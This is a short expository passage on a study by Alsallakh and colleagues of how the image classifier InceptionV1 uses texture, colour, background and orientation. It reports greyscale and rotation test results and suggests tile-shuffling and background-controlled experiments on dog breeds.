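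Alsallakh and colleagues report that units that respond to backgrounds help identify some groups, including fishes. They also found that classes from different groups often share colour and some textures, so a texture unit may be poor evidence for "mammal" but still help distinguish two mammals. The long-coat unit, for example, responds to texture and separates a Pekingese from a beagle.

Converting photographs to greyscale lowered InceptionV1's performance on fruit by 60%, but the paper gives no figure for dogs. According to the paper, colour remains necessary for some look-alike classes, such as green snakes. Rotating photographs by 90 degrees lowered performance by 45% for hoofed mammals and 39% for aquatic birds, but by only 4% for invertebrates, which appear at many angles in the training photographs.

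The rotation results suggest that the network doesn't recognise hoofed mammals by colour alone, because rotation leaves colours unchanged. But rotation also turns the horizon or the waterline on its side, so part of the drop could come from the background. Rotating the animal but not the background would avoid this problem. For breeds, a researcher could cut each dog's image into small tiles and shuffle them on a plain background. This would preserve much of the coat's texture while breaking up the ears and muzzle, so if the network could still distinguish a beagle from a Pekingese, it would be relying mostly on the coat.
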